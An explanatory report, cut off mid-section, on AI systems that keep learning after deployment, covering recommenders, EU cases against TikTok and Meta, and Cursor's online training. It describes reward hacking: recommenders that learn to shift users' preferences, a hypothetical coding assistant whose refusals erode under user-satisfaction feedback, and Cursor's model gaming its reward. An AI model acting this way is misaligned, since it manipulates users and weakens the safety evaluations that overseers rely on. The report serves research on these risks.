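# Which AI systems will first be allowed to keep learning while in use

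## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to keep learning?

Learning in operation is lasting change in an AI system that results from what it encounters in use after its release. Researchers also call it continual learning. Most of today's AI systems do little of it. A chatbot or coding assistant runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Training sets the weights. The public then gets a frozen model, which means that every user gets the same weights until the developer ships a new version.

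Models that stop learning once deployed fall behind events and repeat mistakes that their users have corrected many times. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to let systems keep learning while in use, and some have begun to do so. How much this matters for safety depends on which part of the system changes and on who checks the change before it reaches anyone.

### Why developers freeze their models

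AI developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that freezing is easy to overlook and that evaluation depends on it. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, it tests one saved set of weights, called a checkpoint. The developer then releases the same checkpoint, so the findings apply to the model people use until the next version. If the weights changed during use, the findings would describe an earlier system. In a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan noted that many techniques for evaluation and for alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) assume a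 single static base model.

Freezing a model's weights also protects its safety training. Developers typically teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after it has acquired most of its abilities, and if the weights are then frozen, no later learning can undo that work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, calls this a last-mover advantage. If the model kept learning while in use, its users would have that advantage instead. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, bad actors could easily make a model racist if every piece of user feedback altered its weights, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training.

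### Which parts of a system can learn

A change counts as learning in operation only if it lasts and comes from use. A user who corrects a chatbot gets better answers for the rest of the conversation, because the model processes the conversation so far each time it replies. Unless the product stores the correction, its effect ends with the conversation and does not count as learning in this sense.

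Recursive self-improvement, a common phrase in the AI news of late 2026, usually fails the other condition. The industry uses it to mean that AI helps build the next AI, not that a system learns from users' questions (Xataka, *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*). A preprint from November 2026 is harder to classify. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had an open model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights, and the best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). But the model worked from a set of practice problems, and every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The experiment tested changing weights without training, and the newspaper found no replication of it.

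Updating a model's weights is the most consequential change, since everything the model does passes through them. A developer can use fewer resources by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is added to a frozen model and can be removed later. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says it takes about as much storage as a short phone video. Adapters work well for small adjustments but poorly for large changes in skill.

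The other parts that can change lie outside the network. Memory is text or data that the system stores during use and reads later. Anthropic's chatbot Claude appears to remember its users because the product keeps information from their chats in a separate database. Instructions are text that a system reads before it starts work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a file in which a user or the agent itself can record a project's conventions. A system can also accumulate tools. An agent that writes a script to run a team's tests and keeps it for reuse has gained an ability without any change to its weights. Some designs fit more than one category. Google's Titans, a research architecture from 2024, attaches a small neural module to a frozen core, and the module updates its own weights in real time when it receives surprising input.

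Researchers disagree about whether memory counts as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it doesn't, because the model only looks things up. Its reason is partly practical, since an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. The LessWrong series treats text memory as continual learning, though a weaker form than lasting changes to weights. Usage seems to be moving toward the broader definition. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now largely frames continual learning as context management, meaning the selection of text for the model to read.

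Much of this disagreement is about what "the system" refers to. If it refers to the weights, the Oxford position is true by definition. But people use whole products, and a product that behaves differently in June because of a note it stored in March has changed in a lasting way. Stored memory also makes testing harder, since testers can hardly reproduce months of it before release. So memory counts as learning in operation, though it is the easiest kind to undo.

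### From memory to ungated updates

It helps to arrange the possibilities as a ladder.

| Rung | What changes | Check before the change reaches users | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stored text or data; weights stay the same | Often none | Almost none |
| Scheduled retraining | Weights, in a new version that the developer trains offline | A full round of tests | Days to months |
| Gated update | Weights, in a new checkpoint that learns from recent use | Tests that the checkpoint must pass | Hours |
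| Ungated update | The weights or adapter of the system in service | None | Almost none |

Memory is the lowest level, even though it is fast, because it leaves the tested weights unchanged. The three levels above it are ordered from most testing to least.

Scheduled retraining repeats the usual process of training a model and then deploying it, so calling it learning in operation stretches the term. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a company that trains a new model every month on its coding agent's successful sessions, and rejects the label for this practice. Scheduled retraining still belongs on the ladder because its lessons come from use and gated updates differ from it mainly in pace.

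Many products that vendors describe as continually learning are on these middle rungs. Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, sells a platform for continual learning. According to Inc. Russia, customers take an open model, connect the platform to their work applications and collect data on how well the model performs. The platform then retrains the model automatically, though the founders insist that people keep control of the process. On that description, users meet a series of checkpoints, each frozen while it is in service. So do users of the coding tool Cursor, even though it has updated its model as often as every five hours. The advantage of fixed checkpoints is that somebody can test the current one and restore an earlier one if it turns out badly, which engineers call rollback. A system with ungated updates allows neither unless its developer takes snapshots.

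### Drift in the world and catastrophic forgetting

A frozen model can get worse because the world around it changes, which is called drift. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Lazaridou and colleagues took a language model trained on news published between 1969 and 2017 and tested it on news from 2018 and 2019. It did worse on the new articles, mostly on proper nouns such as "Ardern" and "Khashoggi" and on words introduced by social change. The researchers identified 287 words that had appeared in no document before 2018.

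The natural remedy is to train the model on the new articles, and the researchers did. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, fell by 10% on 2018 and 2019. On all the earlier years it rose by 5%. If every year counts equally, the update made the model worse overall. (Someone who only wants help with current news might still take the trade.)

The decline on the earlier years is a mild instance of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. This happens because the network uses the same weights for old and new learning. Training adjusts those weights to fit the new data, and the old abilities can degrade unless some of the old data is included. Transformer describes the loss as sudden and complete. The news experiment suggests that it can also be gradual, which is arguably more awkward because a 5% decline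 is easier to miss.

Developers have several ways around catastrophic forgetting, but all have drawbacks. They can blend old data with new, or confine the change to an adapter. They can also retrain the whole model on all past and new data, which Verwimp and colleagues described in 2023 as current industry practice. At the time, single large models already took more than 10,000 GPU days to train (one GPU day is one specialised chip running for a day). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, thinks the difficulty is overstated. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in this view, having co-founded Oak Lab, a company set up to build agents that never stop learning.

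Updating a deployed model's weights is a safety concern because its tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of programming languages, with no barrier between them. An update that damages one can also damage the other.

### Six months with one coding assistant

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to show the difference. In the example, CodeBot's developers finish training it in January. Testers find that it refuses to write malware and writes secure code by default, and it then goes on sale.

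If a programming library comes out in March, the frozen version of CodeBot still doesn't suggest it in June. A team that formats its code in an unusual way has to keep correcting the same error. Meanwhile the company collects feedback, then trains, tests and eventually releases a second version. The January test results remain an accurate description of the product for all six months.

If CodeBot keeps learning, its weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. These reactions are the feedback signal, the measured outcome the system learns from. CodeBot picks up the new library within weeks of its release, and repeated corrections start to have an effect. It also changes in ways nobody planned. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at explaining how to exploit them. Some users, mostly honest developers in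 a hurry, push back when it refuses a request. If the feedback signal is user satisfaction, giving way tends to score well, so over thousands of conversations CodeBot refuses less. By June, without any attacker's involvement, the weights differ from the ones that passed the tests.

This thought experiment assumes that the developer allows ungated updates and does nothing to protect the refusals. More limited kinds of learning would change the outcome. With memory alone, CodeBot could store a note about one team's formatting without changing the weights that the testers examined. With gated updates, a test for refusals could detect the decline, provided that the test included requests like the ones that caused it.

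### Bounded, legible and shared updates

The rung on the ladder determines how much checking an update gets, but not how much damage a bad update can do. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws three further distinctions that bear on the damage, all of them matters of degree.

An update is bounded if it must keep the system within a set distance of the version that was tested, and unbounded if there is no such limit. The distance is hard to choose because a small change to the weights can come with a large change in behaviour. In a blog post of November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of the weights in a small model, and the small model's score on a 500-problem maths test went from 7.9% to 48.1%, as The Rio Times recounts. This was a favourable case, since the edit repaired a known bug, but a limit on the number of altered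 weights would still not be much of a safeguard on its own.

Updates also differ in whether a person can read them. People can read a note in a text file, but they usually can't interpret a change to weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* says that even a specialist would struggle to work out what a model was for from weights such as -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191. Astra identified one small network as a player of the video game Pong from its weights alone, but the models in those demonstrations were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Designers can combine the two kinds of update. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same LessWrong series, predicts that some lessons will fit better in text and others in weights, and recommends that safety researchers push the field towards designs that people can interpret and control.

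Finally, an update can stay with one user, like a private note about a programmer's habits, or change the system for all users. A shared update spreads good and bad lessons equally quickly. The LessWrong writers are most concerned about learning that is unbounded, opaque and shared, because then nobody can read what the system has learned, watch it pass between copies or easily remove it.

### Where the large general models stand in late 2026

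As far as public information shows, the large general models still do not learn while in use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployed models learn nothing from their conversations with users, though it acknowledged that outsiders have little information about how often the companies update them.

News from November is consistent with this, though less direct. Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recent progress to AI models that help develop their successors under human oversight. Google released the results as four separate versions of Gemini 4. Google does learn from its users, but through scheduled retraining, which is slower. According to Xataka, the company trains its models on Gemini chats when the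 user has the History setting on, and human reviewers may read some of them.

Anthropic also separates training from release, which allows it to hold back a release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter scornful of the pause, dates the previous releases to 22 September and 9 November, and reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one.

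The flagship chatbots have reached the two lower levels of continued learning: they have memory, and their developers retrain the underlying models on a schedule. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. None of the November statements from Google or Anthropic describes a general model whose weights change while people are using it.

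## Why did recommendation engines come first, and what did it do to their users?

A recommendation engine chooses which videos, products or advertisements to show a user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or buy. The large general models still run on fixed weights in late 2026, but recommenders stopped doing so years ago. By 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had a recommender whose weights changed within minutes of a user's click. Online shops such as Shopee now update their recommenders every day.

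Developers had good reasons to let recommendation engines learn in use first, since the engines get enormous amounts of feedback and a single bad recommendation does little harm. The practice could still be risky, because the same person may see thousands of recommendations a month and the system learns from how that person reacts to them.

### How Monolith learns within minutes

People's interests change much faster than language does, and a model trained on last week's viewing can miss what a user became interested in this morning. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system ByteDance built to keep up with these changes.

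Most of a recommender's weights are in embedding tables, where every user and every video has its own row of numbers. Each row summarises what the model has learned about that user or video. A much smaller neural network combines the rows into a prediction. The full model usually takes up several terabytes.

When a user likes a video, the app writes the like to one data stream. A second stream carries the features, the information the model had when it chose the video, such as the user's ID and the video's ID. A program called the joiner matches the two by a key unique to the request, and each match becomes a training example. A like arrives within seconds, but a purchase can come days after the advertisement that prompted it, so the joiner moves features that have waited a long time from memory to disk.

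A separate copy of the model, which serves no users, trains on these examples as they arrive. Monolith then copies the changes into the serving system, which keeps answering requests during the update. Sending several terabytes every minute would be impractical, so Monolith tracks which rows have changed and sends only those. If 100,000 rows of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. The neural network changes more slowly, so Monolith copies it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

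Liu and colleagues describe no test between the training copy and the serving copy. New rows affect users as soon as they arrive, so Monolith is on the top rung of the ladder, ungated updates. The serving system also combines rows from the last minute with a network from the night before, so it usually matches no single saved version of the model. Monolith takes a daily snapshot, but its purpose is to recover from hardware failures.

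Liu and colleagues name the product as BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. Their paper is therefore good evidence of what the company could do in 2022, but weaker evidence of how TikTok's feed works today.

### What the 14 to 18 percent measures

The best-known result for Monolith comes from a live A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the outcomes. ByteDance tested one of its advertising models with online training, which uses data as it streams in, and with batch training, which uses stored data. The online version did better on each of seven days, by between 14.0% and 18.1%.

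The figure refers to AUC, not to clicks or revenue. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen item that the user clicked above a randomly chosen one that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often the batch version retrained, which matters because online training will look much better compared with a week-old model than with one trained the night before.

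The gap was far smaller in a second experiment. Liu and colleagues took seven days of advertising clicks from a public dataset, trained a model on the first five days and let it keep learning through the last two. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the batch model's AUC was 79.42 to 79.44. The model that kept learning scored 79.66 with an update every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with half-hourly updates. The largest gain was 0.37 points, whereas a 15% rise from an AUC of 79 would take it to about 91. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the two results differ. The batch model in the live test may have been much older, or they may have calculated the 15% from a different base.

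The smaller experiment is probably more useful for thinking about safety. Updating every five hours produced about two-thirds of the total gain, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. On that dataset, at least, a developer could have spent a few hours testing each update before releasing it and kept most of the benefit.

### LiveUpdate and training inside the serving machines

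Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University and a colleague at ByteDance have since tried to update recommendation models faster. The obstacle is the network between the machines that train the model and those that serve it. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte table over an ordinary data-centre connection takes more than 26 minutes, according to *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Their system, LiveUpdate, trains on the serving machines themselves, whose main processors never exceeded about 20% use in ByteDance's records.

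Each serving machine trains an adapter on its last ten minutes of requests and outcomes, while the large embedding table, W, stays frozen. The adapter consists of two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product approximates the change that W needs. To look up user or video number i, the machine calculates W[i] + A[i]B. Small tables are enough because most of the changes follow a few common patterns. In one dataset, three to six patterns accounted for 80% of the variation in rows of 16 numbers. The adapter adds about 2% to the memory used for embeddings.

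The machines exchange their changes at intervals, so users on different machines get slightly different models between exchanges. If two machines have changed the same row, LiveUpdate keeps the change from the machine with the higher ID number, which is arbitrary but quick. LiveUpdate is harder to test than Monolith because there may be no single current model.

Errors accumulate in LiveUpdate's adapters, so every hour it loads a complete set of weights from the training machines. In a two-hour trial, its accuracy advantage began to shrink after about 45 minutes and recovered after the hourly replacement. Replacing the weights limits how far an adapter can drift, but it does not return the system to a version that anyone has tested for safety, because the new weights have also just been trained on live data.

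Yu and colleagues tested LiveUpdate on eight machines set up to imitate a production cluster, using recorded data from two public datasets and from ByteDance rather than live users. Compared with the usual practice of sending only the changed rows, a model with no updates lost between 0.19% and 2.24% of its AUC within an hour, depending on the dataset, while LiveUpdate gained between 0.04% and 0.24%. Updating at all therefore mattered much more than using the newer method. The researchers also estimated a possible revenue gain of 1.60% to 4.11%, but they extrapolated it from earlier studies of how accuracy affects revenue.

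### Shopee no longer compares fresh models with frozen ones

Daily learning is now ordinary enough at Shopee, a large shopping platform, to serve as the baseline in an experiment. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week A/B test on the search page of Shopee's app in the first half of 2026. The control and treatment groups each contained a tenth of users, or more than ten million people. The control model had been learning continually for more than six months.

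The new model raised the value of goods sold per user by 1.75% and advertising revenue per user by 1.53%. When Shopee reversed the change for a week, the two measures fell by 1.21% and 1.50%. Both the old and new models updated on the same daily stream of data, so the test measured the effect of a new transfer method, not the value of continual learning. In this method, one part of the model learns general shopping behaviour and a separate part uses that knowledge to predict clicks and orders.

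A test at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and shopping platform, has the same limitation. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the value of goods sold rose by 0.46% over seven days with an added component that revises the model's first scores. The versions with and without the component were both updated daily.

Shopee's offline experiments are more informative about learning itself, and their results are mixed. Using 28 days of recorded traffic, Wang and colleagues compared a model that learned general shopping behaviour once, at the start, with a model that refreshed this knowledge every day in the same weights it used to predict clicks. The daily refresh slightly lowered the AUC for clicks, from 0.7852 to 0.7837. The two kinds of training pulled the shared weights in different directions. When each kind had its own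 weights, daily refreshing raised the AUC to 0.7867.

Wang and colleagues also tried replay, which mixes old data with new to counter catastrophic forgetting. It scored 0.7732, below the 0.7806 of the model that simply continued training each day. They attribute the lower score to overfitting on old examples and to shopping patterns that never came back.

### Why the domain suited early adoption

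The replay result points to an advantage that recommenders have over chatbots. A chatbot that forgets chemistry while learning this week's news becomes a worse product, but a recommender can forget last year's phone cases with little harm. Monolith even deletes the rows for users and videos that have been inactive for a set time, to save memory.

Recommenders also get far more feedback than most AI systems. Yu and colleagues imitated a major platform by generating 100 million requests every five minutes, which produced 25 gigabytes of new training data each time. One accidental tap hardly matters in that much data. Most of the feedback arrives within seconds, and people produce it by using the app, so the company needs no experts to label the data.

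Individual errors also do little harm. A user who gets a dull video swipes past it. The engine only ranks items that already exist, so it has no trained refusals that an update could weaken. Even losing some of what the model has learned does little damage. Liu and colleagues calculated that in a service with 15 million daily users and 1,000 machines storing the model, a typical hardware failure would occur about every ten days and erase one day of feedback from 15,000 users, a loss they considered acceptable.

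A company can also measure the effect of a change quickly. It can split users between two versions with little more than a rule based on their ID numbers. With ten million people in each group, Shopee could detect changes of less than 1%. If the new version does worse, engineers can switch everyone back.

All of this makes errors easy to find when they show up in the feedback signal. An A/B test that counts clicks and sales will detect a model that has stopped predicting them, but not one that has become better at predicting them because its users have changed.

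### How recommendations change the preferences they learn from

A recommender learns from what people watch, but people can only watch what it shows them. If watching something also makes a person like it more, the system is learning partly from its own earlier effects on people's tastes.

A small simulation illustrates the mechanism, with one user and a feed of two kinds of video, fitness and comedy. On the first day, fitness makes up 55% of the feed. The user finishes 55% of the fitness videos and 45% of the comedy videos, a mild preference for fitness. Whenever the model updates, it sets fitness's share of the feed to fitness's share of the videos the user has finished since the last update. Each day, the user's taste moves 5% of the way towards the feed.

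In symbols, let s be fitness's share of the feed and t the share of fitness videos that the user finishes, with 1 − t for comedy. A daily update gives:

new s = s × t / (s × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t))

new t = t + 0.05 × (s − t)

The table compares a frozen model with models that update weekly and daily. The first number in each cell is the share of fitness content in the feed, and the second is the user's taste for fitness.

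| Day | Frozen model | Weekly updates | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% / 55% | 55% / 55% | 55% / 55% |
| 8 | 55% / 55% | 60% / 55% | 87% / 60% |
| 15 | 55% / 55% | 65% / 56% | over 99% / 70% |
| 22 | 55% / 55% | 72% / 59% | over 99% / 79% |
| 29 | 55% / 55% | 80% / 63% | over 99% / 86% |

With daily updates, content matching a mild preference fills almost the whole feed within two weeks, and the user's taste shifts to match. Weekly updates have the same effect more slowly, because the feed responds to the user's changing taste only at each update. The rule changes the user even though it is designed only to match the feed to past behaviour.

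To the company, this looks like success. The daily model raises the share of videos the user finishes from about half at the start to 86% by day 29. If the user's taste had stayed fixed, the best possible feed would have reached only 55%, because the user would still have finished 55% of the fitness videos. Roughly 30 percentage points of the improvement therefore come from the change in the user, but a company running an A/B test on finished videos would attribute the whole improvement to the model.

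Rolling back the model doesn't fully undo this. Suppose the company restores the original model on day 29 and freezes it. The feed immediately returns to 55% fitness content, but four weeks later the user's taste is still at 62%.

The 5% in the simulation is an invented number. The simulation also leaves out boredom and deliberate variety in the feed, both of which would slow the narrowing. With the 5% set to zero, the feed still narrows, to 83% after a week, but the user doesn't change. The result is therefore worrying only to the extent that real people change.

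### Training that rewards changing the user

A system in this loop can change people by accident, or it can learn to change them because doing so raises its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, examines the second possibility. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive.

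Researchers built a toy recommender in which the choice of articles affected what simulated users liked and whether they came back. In theory, a learner that only predicts the next click gains nothing from changing its users. But when the researchers added an outer layer of training, which kept the learners that performed well over longer periods, the strongest learners improved their scores partly by changing the user population. To prevent this, the researchers rotated learners between groups of users, so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused.

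All of this took place in simulation, but a company does something similar to the outer layer when it runs A/B tests for weeks and keeps the winners. This also selects for performance over longer periods, so the company may end up with a system that shifts users' preferences even though each model in it only predicts clicks.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to check for this before deployment. They used records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' preferences change, then used the model to estimate how a new recommender would change them. They compared this estimate with a set of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would happen without the recommender's influence. In their simulations, recommenders that aimed for long-term engagement learned to move users towards preferences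 that were easier to satisfy. Penalising shifts outside the safe set prevented this while still allowing engagement.

In effect the method is a bounded update with the limit placed on the users instead of the weights. It needs somebody to decide which changes count as natural, though, and nobody can observe how a heavy user of TikTok would have developed without it. The users in the experiments were simulated too. (Chat models that train on users' approval raise a related problem, since they write the content as well as choosing it.)

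### What engagement ranking selects

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues collected posts in February 2023 from the feeds of about 800 users of Twitter, now X. For each user, they compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had put at the top with those the user would have seen in chronological order, and they asked the user about both.

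Among political posts, 62% of those selected by the ranking algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those shown in time order. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46%, compared with 38%. Users said the selected political posts made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not the political ones, where people react strongly to things they would rather not see.

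Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted, which reduced anger and hostility. But users tended to prefer posts from their own side, so this ranking could strengthen echo chambers.

The audit showed a gap between the feedback signal and what users said they wanted, which is the condition for reward hacking. It can't show that users changed as a result, because the researchers compared feeds rather than following people over time.

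### Do real users change?

Field experiments have directly tested how feed ranking affects users, mostly their political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran one without the platform's cooperation, described in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension reordered the participants' feeds, using a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. It showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. Those who saw fewer came to feel warmer towards the other party and those who saw more felt colder, in both cases by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale.

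That is a small shift, but it happened in only ten days. It shows that what a feed ranks highly can affect how people feel, as the simulation assumed, but not that X's own system would push people in a particular direction.

In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

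The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. This asymmetry is the section's most important finding for learning in operation, because engineers can restore an earlier checkpoint in minutes, but users keep the accounts and some of the opinions they picked up. The simulation produced a similar lag from an invented number, while this one occurred in real people and by a different mechanism.

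The same experiment found no significant effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Other studies have found even less. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Participants with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in their polarisation or political knowledge.

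Another null result concerns rabbit holes, where a recommender leads a user to increasingly similar or extreme content. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues built a YouTube-like video site and altered its recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views.

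The null results rule out the crudest worry, that a few sessions with a slanted feed radicalise an ordinary viewer, but they are less informative about slow changes. The Facebook and Instagram study turned the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. On X, turning the algorithm on had an effect, but turning it off had no comparable effect. If the X result holds more widely, studies that only remove an algorithm will tend to miss the effects it has already had.

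None of these experiments compared a recommender that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it. A frozen model that ranks by engagement would also promote angry posts. There is strong evidence that ranking by engagement has side effects and moderate evidence that some of them last, but very little evidence of how much continual updating adds. Platforms could easily run the missing comparison, but the published tests from Shopee and Meituan compare one updating model with another and measure clicks and sales.

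### The European Commission's case against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, already requires the largest services to assess the risks their systems create and take reasonable measures against them. These duties come from Articles 34 and 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The European Commission can therefore find a company in breach for failing to examine a risk properly, even if the size of the harm is uncertain.

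On 6 February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that features of TikTok's app such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission was also concerned about autoplay and the app's highly personalised recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

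On 10 July, the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta's Facebook and Instagram. *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (Dayanç, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. The Commission considered Meta's existing screen-time tools and parental controls ineffective.

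The most recent finding, from 6 November 2026, is about the feedback loop itself. TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of a type of content as a user interacts with it more, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that this can be harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that with every scroll or like "the algorithm serves more of the same" (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

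TikTok already had safeguards against rabbit holes, including measures to vary the feed and a "not interested" button, but the Commission's preliminary view is that they don't work well enough. One reason, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users explicitly ask for. If someone watches a weight-loss video to the end and then presses "not interested", the viewing time counts for more than the button. Milli and colleagues found a similar conflict on Twitter between what people engaged with and what they said they wanted.

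TikTok rejects this account too. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, it called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said its users have direct control over what they see. The same week, TikTok, Google and Meta sued California over a law that restricts potentially addictive features for users under 16.

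All three findings are preliminary. The companies can respond before the Commission decides, and a confirmed breach could bring a fine of up to 6% of global annual turnover. The November case concerns anxiety, eating disorders and self-esteem, particularly among minors, but the best experiments, the field experiments above, measured political attitudes.

The Commission's proposed changes would still allow continual learning. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Giving up viewing time would be the most disruptive change. TikTok gets a viewing time for every video within seconds, without any effort from the user, and this feedback is much of what made fast updates worthwhile. People press "not interested" far less often, so a feed that depended on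 such choices would have less to learn from and would probably adapt more slowly.

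## What has learning from live use done for coding assistants?

A coding assistant gets feedback almost as quickly as a video feed does, because the programmer keeps, changes or deletes its suggestions within seconds or minutes. Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, provides the best documented case of a company using these reactions to update a language model's weights within hours. Its developer did this first with Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit, and then with Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands.

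Cursor has published modest gains, and all the figures are its own. Its account of what went wrong is probably more valuable, because few companies have publicly described how a model learned to game its reward while real people were using it.

### Tab and the reward for staying silent

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

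Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, Cursor's rival GitHub Copilot used a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar examined Copilot's code and found that the filter scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the weights of the model that writes the suggestions.

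To do this, it gave each outcome a reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suppose a programmer is halfway through a familiar line and the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being accepted. Showing it scores 0.15 on average, while showing nothing scores 0. On a blank line, where almost anything could come next, the best guess might have a 10% chance. Showing it then scores −0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing.

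Cursor can move the 25% threshold by changing the rewards. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, would raise it to 50%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and further edits elsewhere in the code.

### Why the data must come from the current checkpoint

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the model's way of choosing actions. Its choices vary somewhat at random, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely and the badly rewarded ones less likely. The formula is:

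∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the state of the user's code, and a is the action, such as showing a particular suggestion. The model takes that action with probability π(a | s, θ) and receives the reward R(s, a). J is the average reward, E means an average over many cases, and ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest.

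For each recorded action, training finds the change in weights that would make the action more likely and multiplies that change by the reward. A negative reward reverses the change, and a reward of zero cancels it. Training then averages the results.

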